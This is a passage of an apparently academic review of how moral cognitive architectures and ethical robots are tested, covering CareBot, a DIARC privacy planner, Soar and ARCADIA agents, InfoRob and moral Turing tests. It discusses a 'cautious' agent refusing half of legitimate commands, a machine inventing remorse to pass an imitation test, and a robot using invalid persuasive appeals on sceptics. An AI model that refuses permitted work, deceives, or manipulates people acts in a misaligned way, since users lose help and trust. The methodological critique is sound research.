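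The presence of a hierarchy is a weak test because many simple rules produce one. If agents that lose a fight become more likely to yield next time, and winners become more likely to hit, ranks will emerge and persist without any schema. A more demanding test would record how often people respond to each of the four actions with each of the same four, such as answering a hit with a retreat, and compare the resulting 16 proportions with those for the agents. Running the program with its schemas switched off would show how much the schemas add.

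Mixing people and agents in one group also complicates the comparison. People respond to how others behave, so a participant among agents that yield may behave differently from one among other people. Agreement between the people and the agents could therefore partly reflect the agents' influence on the participants.

### Learning not to steal apples

In the CLARION and eBICA studies, the researchers supplied the motives or schemas. Plebe, in *A Neural Model of Moral Decisions* (2014), tried instead to show how a simulated brain could acquire a moral inhibition. The work draws on neo-sentimentalism, the philosophical view that moral norms depend essentially on emotions.

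The model's world contains two objects, an apple and an inedible plus shape. Sheets of artificial neurons represent brain regions. The orbitofrontal cortex connects the sight of an object with its taste, and a loop through the ventral striatum strengthens the connection when the taste is pleasant. The amygdala registers negative emotion. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex receives both signals, and its activity determines whether the model takes the object.

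The model learns in two main stages. In the first, it sees the objects in every position and tastes them. Halfway through, it takes apples about 60% of the time, and by the end about 90%, while it takes the plus-shaped object less than 5% of the time. In the second stage, apples in the bottom right of the scene belong to somebody else, and a sad and angry face follows them. By the end, the model takes fewer than 1% of these forbidden apples but still takes over 90% of the free ones. Plebe writes that the model "has learned a moral rule", in the sense of an imperative inhibition against certain actions.

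The procedure for reading a decision out of the simulated neurons bears on how much of this the model learned. Plebe defined three kinds of situation: a free apple, a forbidden apple and a neutral object. For each kind, a formula ranks the neurons in the ventromedial sheet by how much more active they are in that situation than in the others. When a new scene appears, the procedure checks which group of top-ranked neurons is responding most strongly, and so classifies the scene. A fixed table then converts the class into an action:

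- Free apple: take and eat it.
- Forbidden apple: ignore it.
- Neutral object: ignore it.

Plebe wrote this table in advance. Learning explains how the simulated cortex comes to respond differently to free and forbidden apples, but the step from "forbidden" to "leave it alone" comes from the decoder. A useful control would be to run the model with a neutral face in place of the angry one. If the sheet still learned to separate the two kinds of apple, for example by their position, the model would pass the test without using the owner's anger.

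The model could also pass the test using position alone, since a baseline rule of taking every apple except those in the bottom right would get a perfect score. To find out whether the model has learned anything about property, an experimenter could move the owner's apples to another corner and see how quickly the inhibition follows. The percentages have no human comparison, since Plebe did not compare the learning curve with data on how children learn not to take other people's food. Plebe acknowledges that the model covers only one moral situation, leaves out brain areas that are probably involved, such as the hippocampus, and is likely to make only a modest contribution to moral science.

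The 2015 version, MONE, ran in three successive simulations that added internal states such as hunger, and Plebe counted how many forbidden apples the model ate in each. According to Hajdas, the simulations led to the conclusions that moral reasoning needs an intact amygdala and that balancing inner drives against moral norms depends on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Both conclusions agree with published findings on people.

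Research on patients broadly supports the second conclusion. Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues studied 25 people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, 15 with damage elsewhere and 40 healthy controls. Participants chose between resting and making a physical effort to earn rewards for themselves or for another person. Those with ventromedial damage were less prosocial, and exerted less force on another person's behalf than either comparison group.

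However, MONE agrees with such findings only on the direction of the effect. In Plebe's design, the amygdala registers the angry face, so one would expect a model without it to keep eating forbidden apples. Many quite different models would make the same prediction if they gave the amygdala the same role. The patient study allows stricter tests, because its participants with ventromedial damage also earned less and were put off more by effort, and the effects differed between parts of the region. A model that predicted the size of these changes, or which part of the region produces which change, could be wrong in many more ways.

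### How much a good fit proves

Hajdas thinks researchers who model human morality are right to be optimistic, because their architectures "perform well in replicating human behavior". The studies show that the architectures can produce human-like results, but a good fit can be weak evidence that people produce those results in the same way.

One reason is the number of free parameters, the values that researchers can adjust to improve the fit. In the earlier example, the model's means of 4, 3 and 2 missed the human means of 7, 5 and 3 by about 2.2 points. If the researchers can double every rating and subtract 1, the model's means become 7, 5 and 3 and the error disappears, although the model's account of moral judgement has not improved. CLARION's drives give researchers much more freedom, since each drive has a gain, a deficit and a baseline, and researchers must also decide how strongly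 each dilemma stimulates it. Plebe's 2014 paper lists 39 radii and connection strengths for the simulated brain areas, besides the size of each sheet, and does not explain how they were set.

A large number of parameters does not make a model wrong. Some values may come from earlier work or from biology, and others may hardly affect the result. But when researchers choose values by looking at the data, the fit partly measures their freedom to choose. Statisticians have ways to correct for this. The Akaike information criterion, for example, is

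AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

where k is the number of fitted parameters and L is the probability that the model, at its best settings, gives to the observed data. Lower is better. A model with six fitted parameters has to beat a model with two by more than 4 units of ln L before the criterion favours it. Using this approach on an architecture takes some work, because the simulation must yield a probability for each response and not just an average rating.

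The findings on personal force, intention and mental load were published years before 2018, so Bretz and Sun knew which pattern their models had to produce. Explaining known facts is normal in science, but a modeller who knows the answer can keep revising a model until it fits, and readers see only the final version. To address this, a researcher could set Model 2's parameters using only the cases of intended harm, then use it to predict the ratings of side-effect cases. If the model predicted without further adjustment that muscular force would make no difference in those cases, the result would be much harder to attribute to hindsight.

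The choice of rivals also limits what a comparison can show, because a model that beats one rival may still lose to another. Bretz and Sun compared two theories, which gives their study an advantage over the eBICA and MONE studies. But the emotion-reason theory has attracted much criticism, and Christensen and Gomila (2026), in *Rethinking Moral Judgment*, ask what should come after it. Other useful rivals for Model 2 would include the principle of double effect and a simple statistical rule that lowers the rating when intended harm and muscular force occur together. The statistical rule would reproduce the main pattern in the personal-force data with a single number. It would show how much of the fit a simple description can achieve, though it would explain nothing about the mind.

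Predictions that state only a direction are easy to get right by chance. A random guess about which of two actions people will rate lower is correct half the time. A random ordering of three actions matches the human order one time in six, and a random ordering of four matches it one time in 24. A prediction that the mean rating will be within a few tenths of 3.2 on a nine-point scale is much more likely to fail, so its success is stronger evidence for the model.

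Modellers reasonably reply to these worries that an architecture should be judged on many experiments together, not one at a time. Sun says CLARION aims for a more unified account of human cognition, in which emotion, personality and morality all rest on the same system of motivation. Sun's group has used the architecture to simulate skill learning, creative problem solving, the spread of emotions between people and the decline of performance under pressure. A model built only for trolley cases could contain any mechanism that fits, whereas a mechanism that must also explain why people perform badly under pressure can be adjusted less freely to fit the footbridge case.

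The strength of this reply depends on how much stays the same between simulations. If the drives, the equations and most of the parameter values carry over, each new experiment tests them together. But if researchers choose new values for each task, the simulations share mostly a vocabulary, and ten good fits may be little better than one. CLARION could also implement Model 1, whose theory of moral judgement conflicts with Model 2's. This suggests that the architecture by itself rules out rather little, and that the constraint has to come from the settings modellers agree to keep fixed.

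### Predicting choices and speed from people's values

Psychological Value Theory removes some of this freedom. *Moral judgments are value-based decisions driven by culturally stable valuations*, which defends the theory, claims that people don't need a specialised moral system and that moral judgements come from the same process as other decisions about value. Its model takes people's valuations as input and predicts both what they will choose in a moral dilemma and how long they will take.

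A random walk, a standard model of quick decisions, shows why this makes for a stricter test. Suppose a person has to choose which of two victims to save. A running total starts at zero and moves up or down at random, but on average it drifts towards the victim whom the person values more. The decision comes when the total reaches +a or −a. If v is the rate of drift and the noise has a variance of 1 per second, then

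probability of saving the more valued victim = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

average decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

The drift, v, depends on the difference between the two valuations. With a = 1, the equations give these results:

| Difference in value | v | Choose the more valued victim | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 seconds |
| Large | 1.5 | 95% | 0.60 seconds |

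If researchers measure the valuations in a separate task and fix *a* in advance, they cannot adjust *v* for each dilemma. The model must then correctly predict both how often people choose each victim and how long they take, and these two predictions are linked. If people chose the more valued victim 95% of the time but took longer over that choice than over a close one, the model would be wrong even though it had predicted the choices perfectly, and a test based on verdicts alone would not reveal the error.

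The theory attributes similarities between cultures to shared valuations and differences to decision biases. In a random walk, a bias can mean that the total starts nearer to one boundary than the other. The favoured choice then becomes more common and faster, while the opposite choice becomes rarer and slower. Researchers can therefore check whether a cultural difference in choices comes with the difference in speed that a bias implies. The check would be weaker if they estimated the bias from those same choices and times.

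The narrow input that makes such predictions possible also limits what the model can explain. If it receives only the values that people place on those who would live or die, it must predict the same answer whether the agent pushes the man off the footbridge or drops him through a trapdoor. In Greene's experiments, people judged these actions differently, and Bretz and Sun built their second model to explain that difference. The narrow-input model would need a separately measured value for the act of pushing to explain it. Similarly, CLARION's modellers need to fix the strength of CLARION's drives before they look at the moral judgements.

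## Demonstration runs

For four of the nine systems in Hajdas's review, the main evidence is a demonstration run, which counts as a success if the agent takes the action its designers specified in advance. The four are a care robot built on LIDA, a campus robot on DIARC, a home robot on Soar and a key-carrying agent on ARCADIA.

### A care robot that hears a call

Tamas Madl and Stan Franklin describe CareBot, a simulated robot, in a chapter of *A Construction Manual for Robots' Ethical Systems*, edited by Trappl (2015). CareBot moves around a two-dimensional world that contains elderly or disabled patients, a kitchen, a power outlet, food, drinks and medicine. It fetches things for patients, recharges itself, and alerts a carer if a patient has no vital signs.

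In the main example, CareBot has just brought food to one patient when another calls out. It can hand over the food or respond to the call. In LIDA, small pieces of code group related items in working memory into coalitions, which compete to determine the robot's response. One coalition links the nearby patient with the goal of delivering the food, and another links the call with the patient who made it. The coalition with the highest activation wins, LIDA broadcasts its contents to the other modules, and the robot takes an action that fits those contents.

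An ordinary call from the second patient has too low an activation to take priority, so CareBot hands over the food. If a detector classes the call as a medical emergency, it gets a much higher activation and CareBot attends to the second patient instead.

The chapter gives no formal success criterion beyond this expected behaviour and no number of runs. Madl and Franklin write that the food coalition would "presumably" win, which reads more like a prediction based on the design than a recorded result.

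In a harder, hypothetical variant, the first patient is diabetic and has asked for a very sugary dessert. Madl and Franklin propose a detector for sugary food that would activate a "concern" node and lead the robot to contact a human. If nobody answered, the robot would have to weigh the patient's autonomy against their health by simulating both actions internally. LIDA could not yet do this, which was the hardest part of the case.

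The paper concludes that full ethical frameworks are too difficult to implement with current methods, but that simplified problems in a narrow domain might be tractable. It describes most cognitive architectures, including LIDA, as far from adequate for human-like ethics.

*A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making* aimed to show that general decision mechanisms can make many moral decisions. CareBot gives some support for this, because it handles an emergency and a food delivery through the same competition. But the designers supplied the detector that makes the morally important distinction between an emergency and an ordinary call.

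The outcome also depends on the activation values. Suppose, for illustration, that the food coalition has an activation of 0.7, an ordinary call 0.4 and a clear emergency 0.9. CareBot then does the right thing in both situations the chapter describes. But if a patient who has fallen calls out faintly, and the detector gives that call only 0.6, CareBot will serve the food first. A test with one ordinary call and one obvious emergency would not reveal this problem.

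### A forbidden photograph

In the DIARC study, Jackson and colleagues gave a robot the same command, to report the occupants, in a corridor, a laboratory, a study room and a washroom. The robot must make a noise to get people's attention, then take a picture, and then report the occupants. The planner can return either a plan with these three steps or no plan.

A place-recognition program labels the room from laser scans. The designers write each norm as a context and something that the context forbids, permits or requires. The planner turns the washroom norm into a condition that must hold at every step *k* of a plan:

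¬(washroomₖ ∧ pictureₖ)

Under this norm, the robot must never be in the washroom at a step where it has taken a picture. A solver then searches for a sequence of actions that satisfies the norm, the goal and the preconditions of each action. In the corridor, it finds the sequence noise, picture, report. In the washroom, there is no solution, because the report requires an earlier picture and the norm rules out a picture at every step. The solver then returns a minimal set of conflicting requirements, which the researchers hope to turn into a spoken refusal.

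This lookahead improves on DIARC's earlier goal manager, which checked only the immediate action and could not vary its prohibitions by room. Given the same command, the earlier manager could have allowed the attention noise before checking the next step, which was forbidden.

The planner passed in all four rooms, and Jackson and colleagues concluded that their approach lets a robot take context into account when rejecting impermissible plans. Other roboticists evidently found this kind of evidence acceptable, since the paper was a finalist for a best-paper award in cognitive robotics.

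The three ordinary rooms make the test more informative than the washroom alone would. An agent can avoid every forbidden act by refusing every order, so a good test also has to count refusals of permissible commands. An agent that always refused would be wrong in all three ordinary rooms. Still, these rooms test only one command, so they are a small check.

As printed, the norm might cause a needless refusal because it concerns having taken a picture, not the act of taking one. In planning languages of this kind, a fact normally stays true until an action makes it false. If nothing resets the fact that a picture has been taken, the planner would reject a plan to photograph the laboratory and then enter the washroom to announce a fire drill, even though nobody would take a picture in the washroom.

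The rule is also too permissive, because it would let the robot photograph the washroom from the corridor through an open door. The four-room test could not expose either fault, because every plan in it begins and ends in the same room and, under the rule, the room is the only morally relevant fact.

### A home robot that ranks food requests

*Application of soar cognitive agent based on utilitarian ethics theory* (Van Dang, Tran and colleagues, 2017), a four-page conference paper, presents a home robot that receives requests for food from simulated family members. According to Hajdas, the agent receives data about the family members' health in each run. It can obey a request, refuse it or partly obey, for example by suggesting a different food. It gives each available action a utility score and picks the action with the highest score.

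A run succeeds if the agent ranks the actions and selects the one with the highest score. Hajdas does not say how many runs there were and reports that the paper's conclusions mostly restate the simulation results. The researchers plan to add deontological reasoning later.

This criterion tests whether the agent follows its own scores, not whether the scores are sensible. Suppose someone with diabetes asks for cake, and the agent scores each action by adding its value for obedience to its value for health, multiplied by a weight. The numbers here are invented:

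| Action | Obedience | Health | Utility if health has weight 2 | Utility if health has weight 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring the cake | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.75 |
| Suggest fruit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.625 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent suggests fruit when the weight is higher and brings the cake when it is lower. Both runs count as successes because the agent picks its highest-scoring action in each, so the test would not show a designer that the weight was set badly.

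Hajdas describes the robot's ethics as a utilitarianism inspired by Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, but the two fit together poorly. In Trappl's version, the first law forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction, and the second requires it to obey orders unless they conflict with the first. This ranking is strict, so no amount of obedience can make up for harm. A sum of utilities allows obedience to outweigh harm, as the last column of the table shows.

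Members of the same group later worked more directly with Asimov's laws. In *Application of modified Asimov's laws to the agent of home service robot* (2018), Van Dang, Jun and colleagues developed a Soar agent that considers people's health when delivering food, particularly if they are elderly or ill. A request for which the ranking and the sum give different answers would be a better test than one for which they agree, provided that a person had decided the right answer independently of the agent's scoring function.

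### An agent that leaves a key alone

The ARCADIA experiment concerns self-control. Bello and Bridewell argued in 2017 that AI researchers had come to equate agency with maximising reward and no longer considered its connection with personal accountability. Their 2025 paper, *Self-control on the path toward artificial moral agency*, treats self-control as a foundation that an agent needs whichever ethical theory it follows.

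Hajdas describes an agent that carries a green key through a simple simulated grid and comes across a yellow one. The designers define taking the yellow key as immoral and bringing the green one to base as good. The program uses a hard-coded rule to detect that the two actions conflict, and the agent should then keep to the action it already intends. A run succeeds if the agent leaves the yellow key and continues to the base with the green one. Hajdas describes only this scenario and does not report the number of runs.

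Bello and Bridewell describe the agent as a simplified, incomplete prototype with some of the components needed for self-control, and they plan to add others. They also want a more robust representation of desires. Desires matter for interpreting the test because leaving the yellow key alone shows self-control only if the agent has some inclination to take it, and a program with no such inclination would behave the same way.

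### What a single success can prove

A defender of these studies can reply that they were meant as existence proofs. One working example is enough to show that a laser scanner, a place recogniser, a language system and a planner can be connected so that a privacy norm blocks a plan. Getting separately built components to exchange the right information is difficult, and a failed demonstration would have revealed a real problem.

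The state of the field strengthens this defence. In *The Case for Explicit Ethical Agents*, Scheutz (2017) wrote that no cognitive architecture had even rudimentary moral competence, meaning the ability to judge situations by norms and values and to make sound decisions. When so little exists, even a small working system is useful because other researchers can copy, criticise and extend it. Presenting CareBot and the ARCADIA agent as partial implementations also fits the aim of giving others something to build on.

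The defence covers claims that something is possible, but not claims about how well an agent will behave in general. Researchers can move from the first kind of claim to the second within a few sentences. Jackson and colleagues report on one norm and one command, but their abstract claims much more broadly that the integrated system will allow a robot to reject inappropriate commands.

Nor does a success show that the agent needed its architecture. Very short programs would pass the runs that these four studies describe:

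| Agent | A simpler program that would also pass |
|---|---|
| LIDA care robot | Respond to emergency calls; otherwise finish the current task |
| DIARC campus robot | Refuse in the washroom; elsewhere make a noise, take a picture and report |
| Soar home robot | Sort the actions by score and take the first |
| ARCADIA agent | Carry the green key to base and ignore everything else |

These programs serve the same purpose as the baseline rules for MoralDM. An architecture may still be useful because it may handle many tasks that the short program cannot, but the evidence for its value has to come from those tasks.

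### Rescue trials that exposed a failure

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), by Alan Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu, describes a more informative demonstration with small physical robots. One robot had to keep others, which stood in for people, from falling into a hole. It chose its actions by simulating what would happen after each one. The robot did not run on any of the six architectures described earlier, but the designers judged success in the same way, by specifying the desired outcome and watching for it.

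When one stand-in headed for the hole, the rescuer could intercept it. The researchers then sent two stand-ins towards the hole at the same time. In some trials the rescuer saved one, and in a few it saved both. In 14 of 33 trials it lost so much time wavering between them that it saved neither.

The rescuer failed completely in 14 of 33 trials and saved at least one person in the other 19 (58%). A single run would probably have shown a success, and three runs in a row would all have succeeded about 19% of the time (0.58³ ≈ 0.19). Repeating the experiment revealed the weakness and allowed a rough estimate of how often it occurs. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of complete failure is about 27% to 59%.

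The trials could differ because physical robots start in slightly different positions, their wheels slip and their sensors are noisy. The second stand-in changed the task itself by creating a conflict that was absent with one person, and the mechanism that had worked for one person often failed.

The criterion was also independent of the rescuer's own calculations, since anyone watching could see whether a stand-in had reached the hole. A rescuer that always picked its highest-scoring action could switch targets as the scores changed and arrive too late for both. Each of those choices would be correct under the Soar study's criterion.

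Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) later based an architecture for ethical robots on the idea of simulating actions in advance. They argue that robots will need better moral judgement as their abilities grow, because machines with more freedom have a greater need for moral standards.

### How many runs are enough

A simple calculation shows how little a short series of successes rules out. Suppose an agent fails in a proportion *p* of the situations it will meet. If researchers test it in *n* situations drawn independently from that population, the chance of seeing no failures is

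(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect record at 95% confidence, set this chance equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 runs, 0.05^(1/20) is about 0.861, so *p* is about 0.139. An agent that fails in roughly 14% of situations, or one in seven, would still get through 20 runs without a failure one time in 20. The limit falls slowly as the number of runs rises:

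| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The researchers chose the four rooms in the DIARC test instead of sampling them at random from the situations the robot will face, so the row for four runs does not strictly apply. Three of the four rooms also test the same thing, that the norm does not apply outside washrooms. The calculation therefore gives the best case, and hand-picked situations may support much weaker conclusions.

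It is just as important that the runs are independent. A program with no randomness produces the same output every time it receives the same input, so twenty repetitions count as one test and the limit stays at 95%. Adding random noise inside the program helps a little, because repeated runs then show how often the noise changes the decision, but they still test only one situation.

The DIARC study's use of recorded sensor data shows why testing in new situations matters. Jackson and colleagues note that lighting, furniture and human activity can change from day to day, which makes it hard for a robot to recognise a place. Replaying an old scan leaves these changes out. Suppose the recogniser mistook the washroom for a study room on 2% of later visits. Even a flawless planner would then approve a forbidden picture on those visits, because it would apply the study room's norms to the washroom.

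### Making the tests harder to pass

The most direct improvement is to test the program on held-out cases, which someone else writes and the designers do not see until they have finished the program. For CareBot, these might include a faint call from a patient in danger, a loud call about a lost television remote, and two emergencies at once. The designers should state the acceptable outcomes for each case before the run, because afterwards they could easily justify whatever the robot did.

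Madl and Franklin propose a more demanding method than the example they describe. They borrow test-driven development from software engineering, in which programmers write the tests for a feature before the feature itself. Developers would write simple moral tests for each thing a robot can do, with acceptable and unacceptable outcomes. If a patient falls, for instance, acceptable responses include calling for help, checking for injuries and calling an ambulance if necessary.

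The developers would repeat every test after each change to the program. Suppose they add a rule that sends the robot to recharge when its battery is low. If the robot now goes to the power outlet while a patient lies on the floor, the old test fails. Madl and Franklin suggest legal cases and UNESCO's bioethics casebooks as sources of tests, but they do not report results from tests drawn from them.

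Repeated tests of this kind are good for finding faults but less reliable for estimating how many remain, because developers will revise the program until it passes them all. How the robot handles something new can only be tested with cases that were not used in the revisions.

Madl and Franklin also suggest running the tests while the robot is in service and switching it off if any fail. That would stop some harmful actions, but a care robot that switches itself off may leave a patient without medicine, so the tests would also need to cover the consequences of stopping.

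Counts of needless refusals should appear beside counts of harmful obedience. Suppose three agents each receive 100 commands, of which ten are impermissible:

| Agent | Impermissible commands refused | Permissible commands refused | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 9 of 10 | 2 of 90 | 97 |
| Cautious | 10 of 10 | 45 of 90 | 55 |
| Always obeys | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 90 |

The cautious agent is the best of the three if only refusals of bad orders count, but it also turns down half of all legitimate requests. The agent that always obeys looks nearly as good as the selective one when only their totals are compared. Reporting both kinds of error prevents these misleading comparisons and lets readers decide how many needless refusals they would accept to prevent one harmful act, a number that will differ between a robot that delivers snacks and one that handles dangerous drugs.

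CareBot's proposed protection for diabetic patients would benefit from testing with non-diabetic patients as well. Madl and Franklin describe a "concern" node that responds to sugary food. Unless the designers also connect this node to the patient's diagnosis, the robot may call a carer whenever anyone asks for dessert. A test with only diabetic patients would not detect this error.

Comparing the architecture with a simpler program would show whether its added complexity is useful. The demonstrations include too few cases to settle this. One rule that refuses a single command in the washroom is enough to pass the DIARC test. With 50 commands and four rooms, a programmer writing such rules might have to specify 200 decisions.

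The planner needs only the original norm, provided that each action has a correct list of preconditions and effects. Researchers could test this advantage by adding a command that requires taking a picture several steps later, such as checking whether a room is tidy, without adding a moral rule. The planner should refuse the command in the washroom, whereas the short program would carry it out.

Researchers can also remove a component to test whether it produced the success they credit to it. If they delete the privacy norm, the DIARC planner should return a plan to photograph the washroom. If it still finds no plan, something other than the norm was blocking the plan.

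For the ARCADIA agent, it is essential to compare the original run with one in which the self-control component is switched off. Without that component, the agent should abandon its errand and pick up the yellow key. If it still carries the green key to base, the original run contained no temptation to resist. In CareBot, researchers could keep the detectors but replace LIDA's competition between coalitions with a fixed list of priorities. If the robot then made the same choices across a wide range of calls, the detectors would explain its behaviour.

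## People as judges

Some researchers ask people from outside the project to talk to the system or read its answers, and then rate the answers. These people decide what counts as success, whereas in a demonstration run the designers do. Of the six agent-building studies that Hajdas reviewed, only the one on ACT-R used outside judges.

### A robot that argues for masks

*A Storytelling Robot Managing Persuasive and Ethical Stances via ACT-R* (Augello, Città and colleagues, 2021) describes InfoRob, a robot built to talk with people about COVID-19 rules and vaccines. Pandemic restrictions kept visitors out of the laboratory, so participants met an animated version of the robot on a web page.

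InfoRob's ACT-R model uses a set of needs to steer the conversation. The robot starts with an unmet need for social contact, which it satisfies by greeting the user. It then has to find out what the user knows and intends. If the user is unwilling to wear a mask or be vaccinated, the robot develops a need to argue and picks one of three techniques at random: an appeal to what most people believe, an appeal to authority, or framing, which here means stressing what the listener stands to lose. Augello and colleagues chose these techniques because they work on fast, automatic thinking, and acknowledge that such appeals can persuade people even when invalid as arguments.

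The ethical part of the dialogue comes later, when the robot asks the user to imagine being allergic to mask material. In its "open-minded" mode, it can then suggest keeping a distance and washing hands often as an alternative. Otherwise it offers no alternative. The program chose the mode at random at the start of each dialogue. The open-minded mode is based on virtue ethics, in which a good arguer takes the other person's point of view seriously.

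The 63 participants were Italian speakers, recruited mainly from Facebook groups but also through WhatsApp. The researchers deliberately approached people who had criticised vaccines. After the dialogue, participants answered a questionnaire on scales from 1 to 10. Hajdas describes the questionnaire as measuring perceived ethicality, persuasiveness and engagement, but the questions fit those labels only loosely.

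| Topic | What participants rated | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | The quality of the interaction | Mean 8.79, standard deviation 1.66 |
| Persuasiveness | Agreement with six statements about masks and vaccines | Among sceptics, higher after framing or an appeal to authority, but not after an appeal to the majority |
| Persuasiveness | Whether imagining the allergy made them re-evaluate their earlier views | Mean above 7.5 with the open-minded robot |
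| Ethicality | Whether the robot seemed willing to take their needs into account | No comparison of the two modes |
| Usefulness | Whether such a system would help to raise awareness | Mean 7.65, standard deviation 2.20 |
| Usefulness | Whether a physical robot would help more | Mean 6.57, standard deviation 2.73 |

None of the questions was about whether the robot had behaved ethically. The closest was about the user's needs, and would have been a natural test of the open-minded mode. Augello and colleagues instead compared the modes on re-evaluation, and concluded that storytelling made the dialogue more persuasive only when the robot followed virtue ethics.

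That conclusion is hard to accept as it stands because the open-minded robot also gave people an extra piece of practical advice, and they may have responded to the advice rather than to any sign of open-mindedness. It is also unclear in which direction people re-evaluated their views. Only four of the 63 disagreed with wearing a mask, so a high score from the others might mean that they had become more sympathetic to people who don't wear one.

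The ethical mode also doesn't affect how the robot argues. An open-minded InfoRob can still use an invalid appeal to authority on a sceptic, and if the sceptic gives in, the persuasion score goes up. Augello and colleagues note that the robot cannot tell when such techniques are ethically acceptable, and call for more work on the problem.

### What 63 participants can reveal

The comparison between the two modes came without a significance test, and Augello and colleagues do not state how many people met each version. If the random choice split the participants almost evenly, there were 31 in one group and 32 in the other. For groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the smallest true difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

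d = 2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where d is in standard deviations. Here d is about 0.7. The standard deviations in the table run from 1.66 to 2.73, so the open-minded mode would have to shift the average answer by roughly 1.2 to 1.9 points for the study to detect it reliably.

A smaller effect could still matter. If the mode raised the average by half a point and the standard deviation were 2.2, a study of this size would have only about a one in seven chance of finding a significant difference. An 80% chance would require about 300 people in each group.

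There is far less evidence on the persuasive techniques because the robot used them only on people who resisted its advice, four on masks and seven on vaccines. If two of the seven heard one argument and five heard another, the formula gives a d of 2.3, or about five points on the ten-point scale, and it is too optimistic for groups this small. One unusual participant could easily produce a difference between such groups.

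Augello and colleagues call the evaluation exploratory and say it included too few sceptics for definitive conclusions. They plan to recruit more participants and to test a physical robot. Even so, they describe the sceptics' average rating of the dialogue, between 5 and 5.5 out of 10, as "quite impressive".

As with the demonstration runs, showing what ACT-R contributes would require a comparison with a simpler program, in this case a script that delivers the robot's sentences in a fixed order. A larger sample would not show this, because the designers wrote the sentences in advance and ACT-R only chose which one to use and when.

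### Machine and human side by side

InfoRob's participants rated a robot with no human speaker for comparison. In *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent* (2000), Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a moral Turing test, which includes a human. They adapted Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge questions a hidden human and a hidden computer. In their version, the conversation is about morality, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which.

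A machine could fail this test by giving answers noticeably wiser or more patient than a person's, because the judge would identify it at once. Allen, Varner and Zinser therefore suggested a comparative version, in which the judge reads descriptions of what a human and a machine did, with identifying details removed, and says which of the two acted less morally. The machine passes if judges do not pick it significantly more often than the human.

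The human's behavior sets the standard in this version, and that standard may be low. If a care worker ignores a patient's call for an hour and a robot ignores it for fifty minutes, the robot would pass even though neither acted well.

In *GENETH*, Anderson and Anderson used what they called an Ethical Turing Test to evaluate GenEth, a program that questions ethicists about cases in a particular domain and generalises their answers into an ethical principle that a machine can apply. Five ethicists each answered 28 multiple-choice questions about what a machine should do, and 123 of their 140 answers (88%) matched the system's.

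One of the five judges was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system in all 28 answers. Without those answers, agreement falls to 95 of 112, or 85%. Some of the questions came from cases used to train the system, so the result only partly shows how well the principles extend to new cases.

In this procedure, the ethicists supplied an answer key, much as the majority of participants did for MoralDM. Despite its name, the procedure has little in common with Turing's test, because nobody tried to identify a machine or compared the quality of two answers. Experts may also disagree about the correct answers. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an earlier program by the Andersons and others that learned from a single medical ethicist and could not learn from two who disagreed.

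### The case against imitation

Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, object to judging autonomous systems by imitation, partly because they worry about deception. If a judge asks what it felt like to betray a friend, a machine that makes up a story of remorse is more likely to pass than one that reveals itself as a machine by truthfully saying it has no friends. The test thus rewards dishonesty that most people would count against a moral agent.

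Imitation can also hide poor reasoning. Two hospital robots might both refuse to reveal a patient's diagnosis to a visitor, one because it applies a confidentiality rule and the other because it has learned that refusals sound responsible. Their transcripts could be identical until a doctor entitled to the information asks for it. Arnold and Scheutz therefore prefer verification, in which designers make a system's norms and decisions explicit enough to check.

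They also argue that a machine may pass while doing less good than it could. A robot that can watch twenty patients at once should probably not copy a nurse who can watch only two, because it would then overlook emergencies it was able to notice.

Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, add that the test measures how well an agent talks about morality, whereas morality is mainly about how the agent acts. For example, many people can explain why a promise matters and still break it.

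Defenders of the test can answer some of these objections by using the comparative version. The machine does not have to pass as human, because the judge is not trying to identify it, and it is not penalized for doing better than the human. Judges can read descriptions of actions instead of holding a conversation, as Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed. A judge who can ask further questions can also probe the reasoning, for example by asking whether the answer would change if the visitor were the patient's doctor.

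Another reason to consult people is that some moral failings are visible mainly to the people they affect. A designer inspecting a care robot's rules may see nothing wrong with a reminder that patients find humiliating. The patients' complaints are evidence about the robot's conduct that no proof about its rules would provide.

This defence only partly answers the objection. Follow-up questions reveal only the faults a judge thinks to look for, and a system that behaves well in conversation may behave differently when it controls a robot arm. People's ratings are therefore a reasonable measure of how a system's conduct comes across, but a poor substitute for knowing why it acted.

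### GPT-4 against undergraduates

For two decades, these arguments rested on little data. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* that, to their knowledge, nobody had systematically tested either version. The study used GPT-4, a language model that newer systems have since overtaken and that lacks the fixed modules of ACT-R or Soar. But researchers could apply its method to any system that explains its moral judgements in words.

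The researchers used ten short scenarios. Five described moral transgressions, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, and five described breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. They asked 68 philosophy undergraduates to explain why each act was or was not wrong, and kept the best answer to each scenario. GPT-4 answered the same questions, with a limit of 600 characters. The selection favoured the humans because GPT-4 had only one attempt at each question.

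Of 299 American adults who completed the survey, 286 passed the attention and comprehension checks. The researchers had calculated beforehand that they needed at least 197 to detect a small-to-medium effect. Participants first compared the two passages in each pair on ten qualities without being told that a computer had written some of them, and only seven guessed this. After being told, they tried to identify the computer's passages.

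GPT-4 passed the comparative test. It did better on most of the qualities, including virtue, fairness, trustworthiness and intelligence, with no reliable difference in compassion, emotion or bias.

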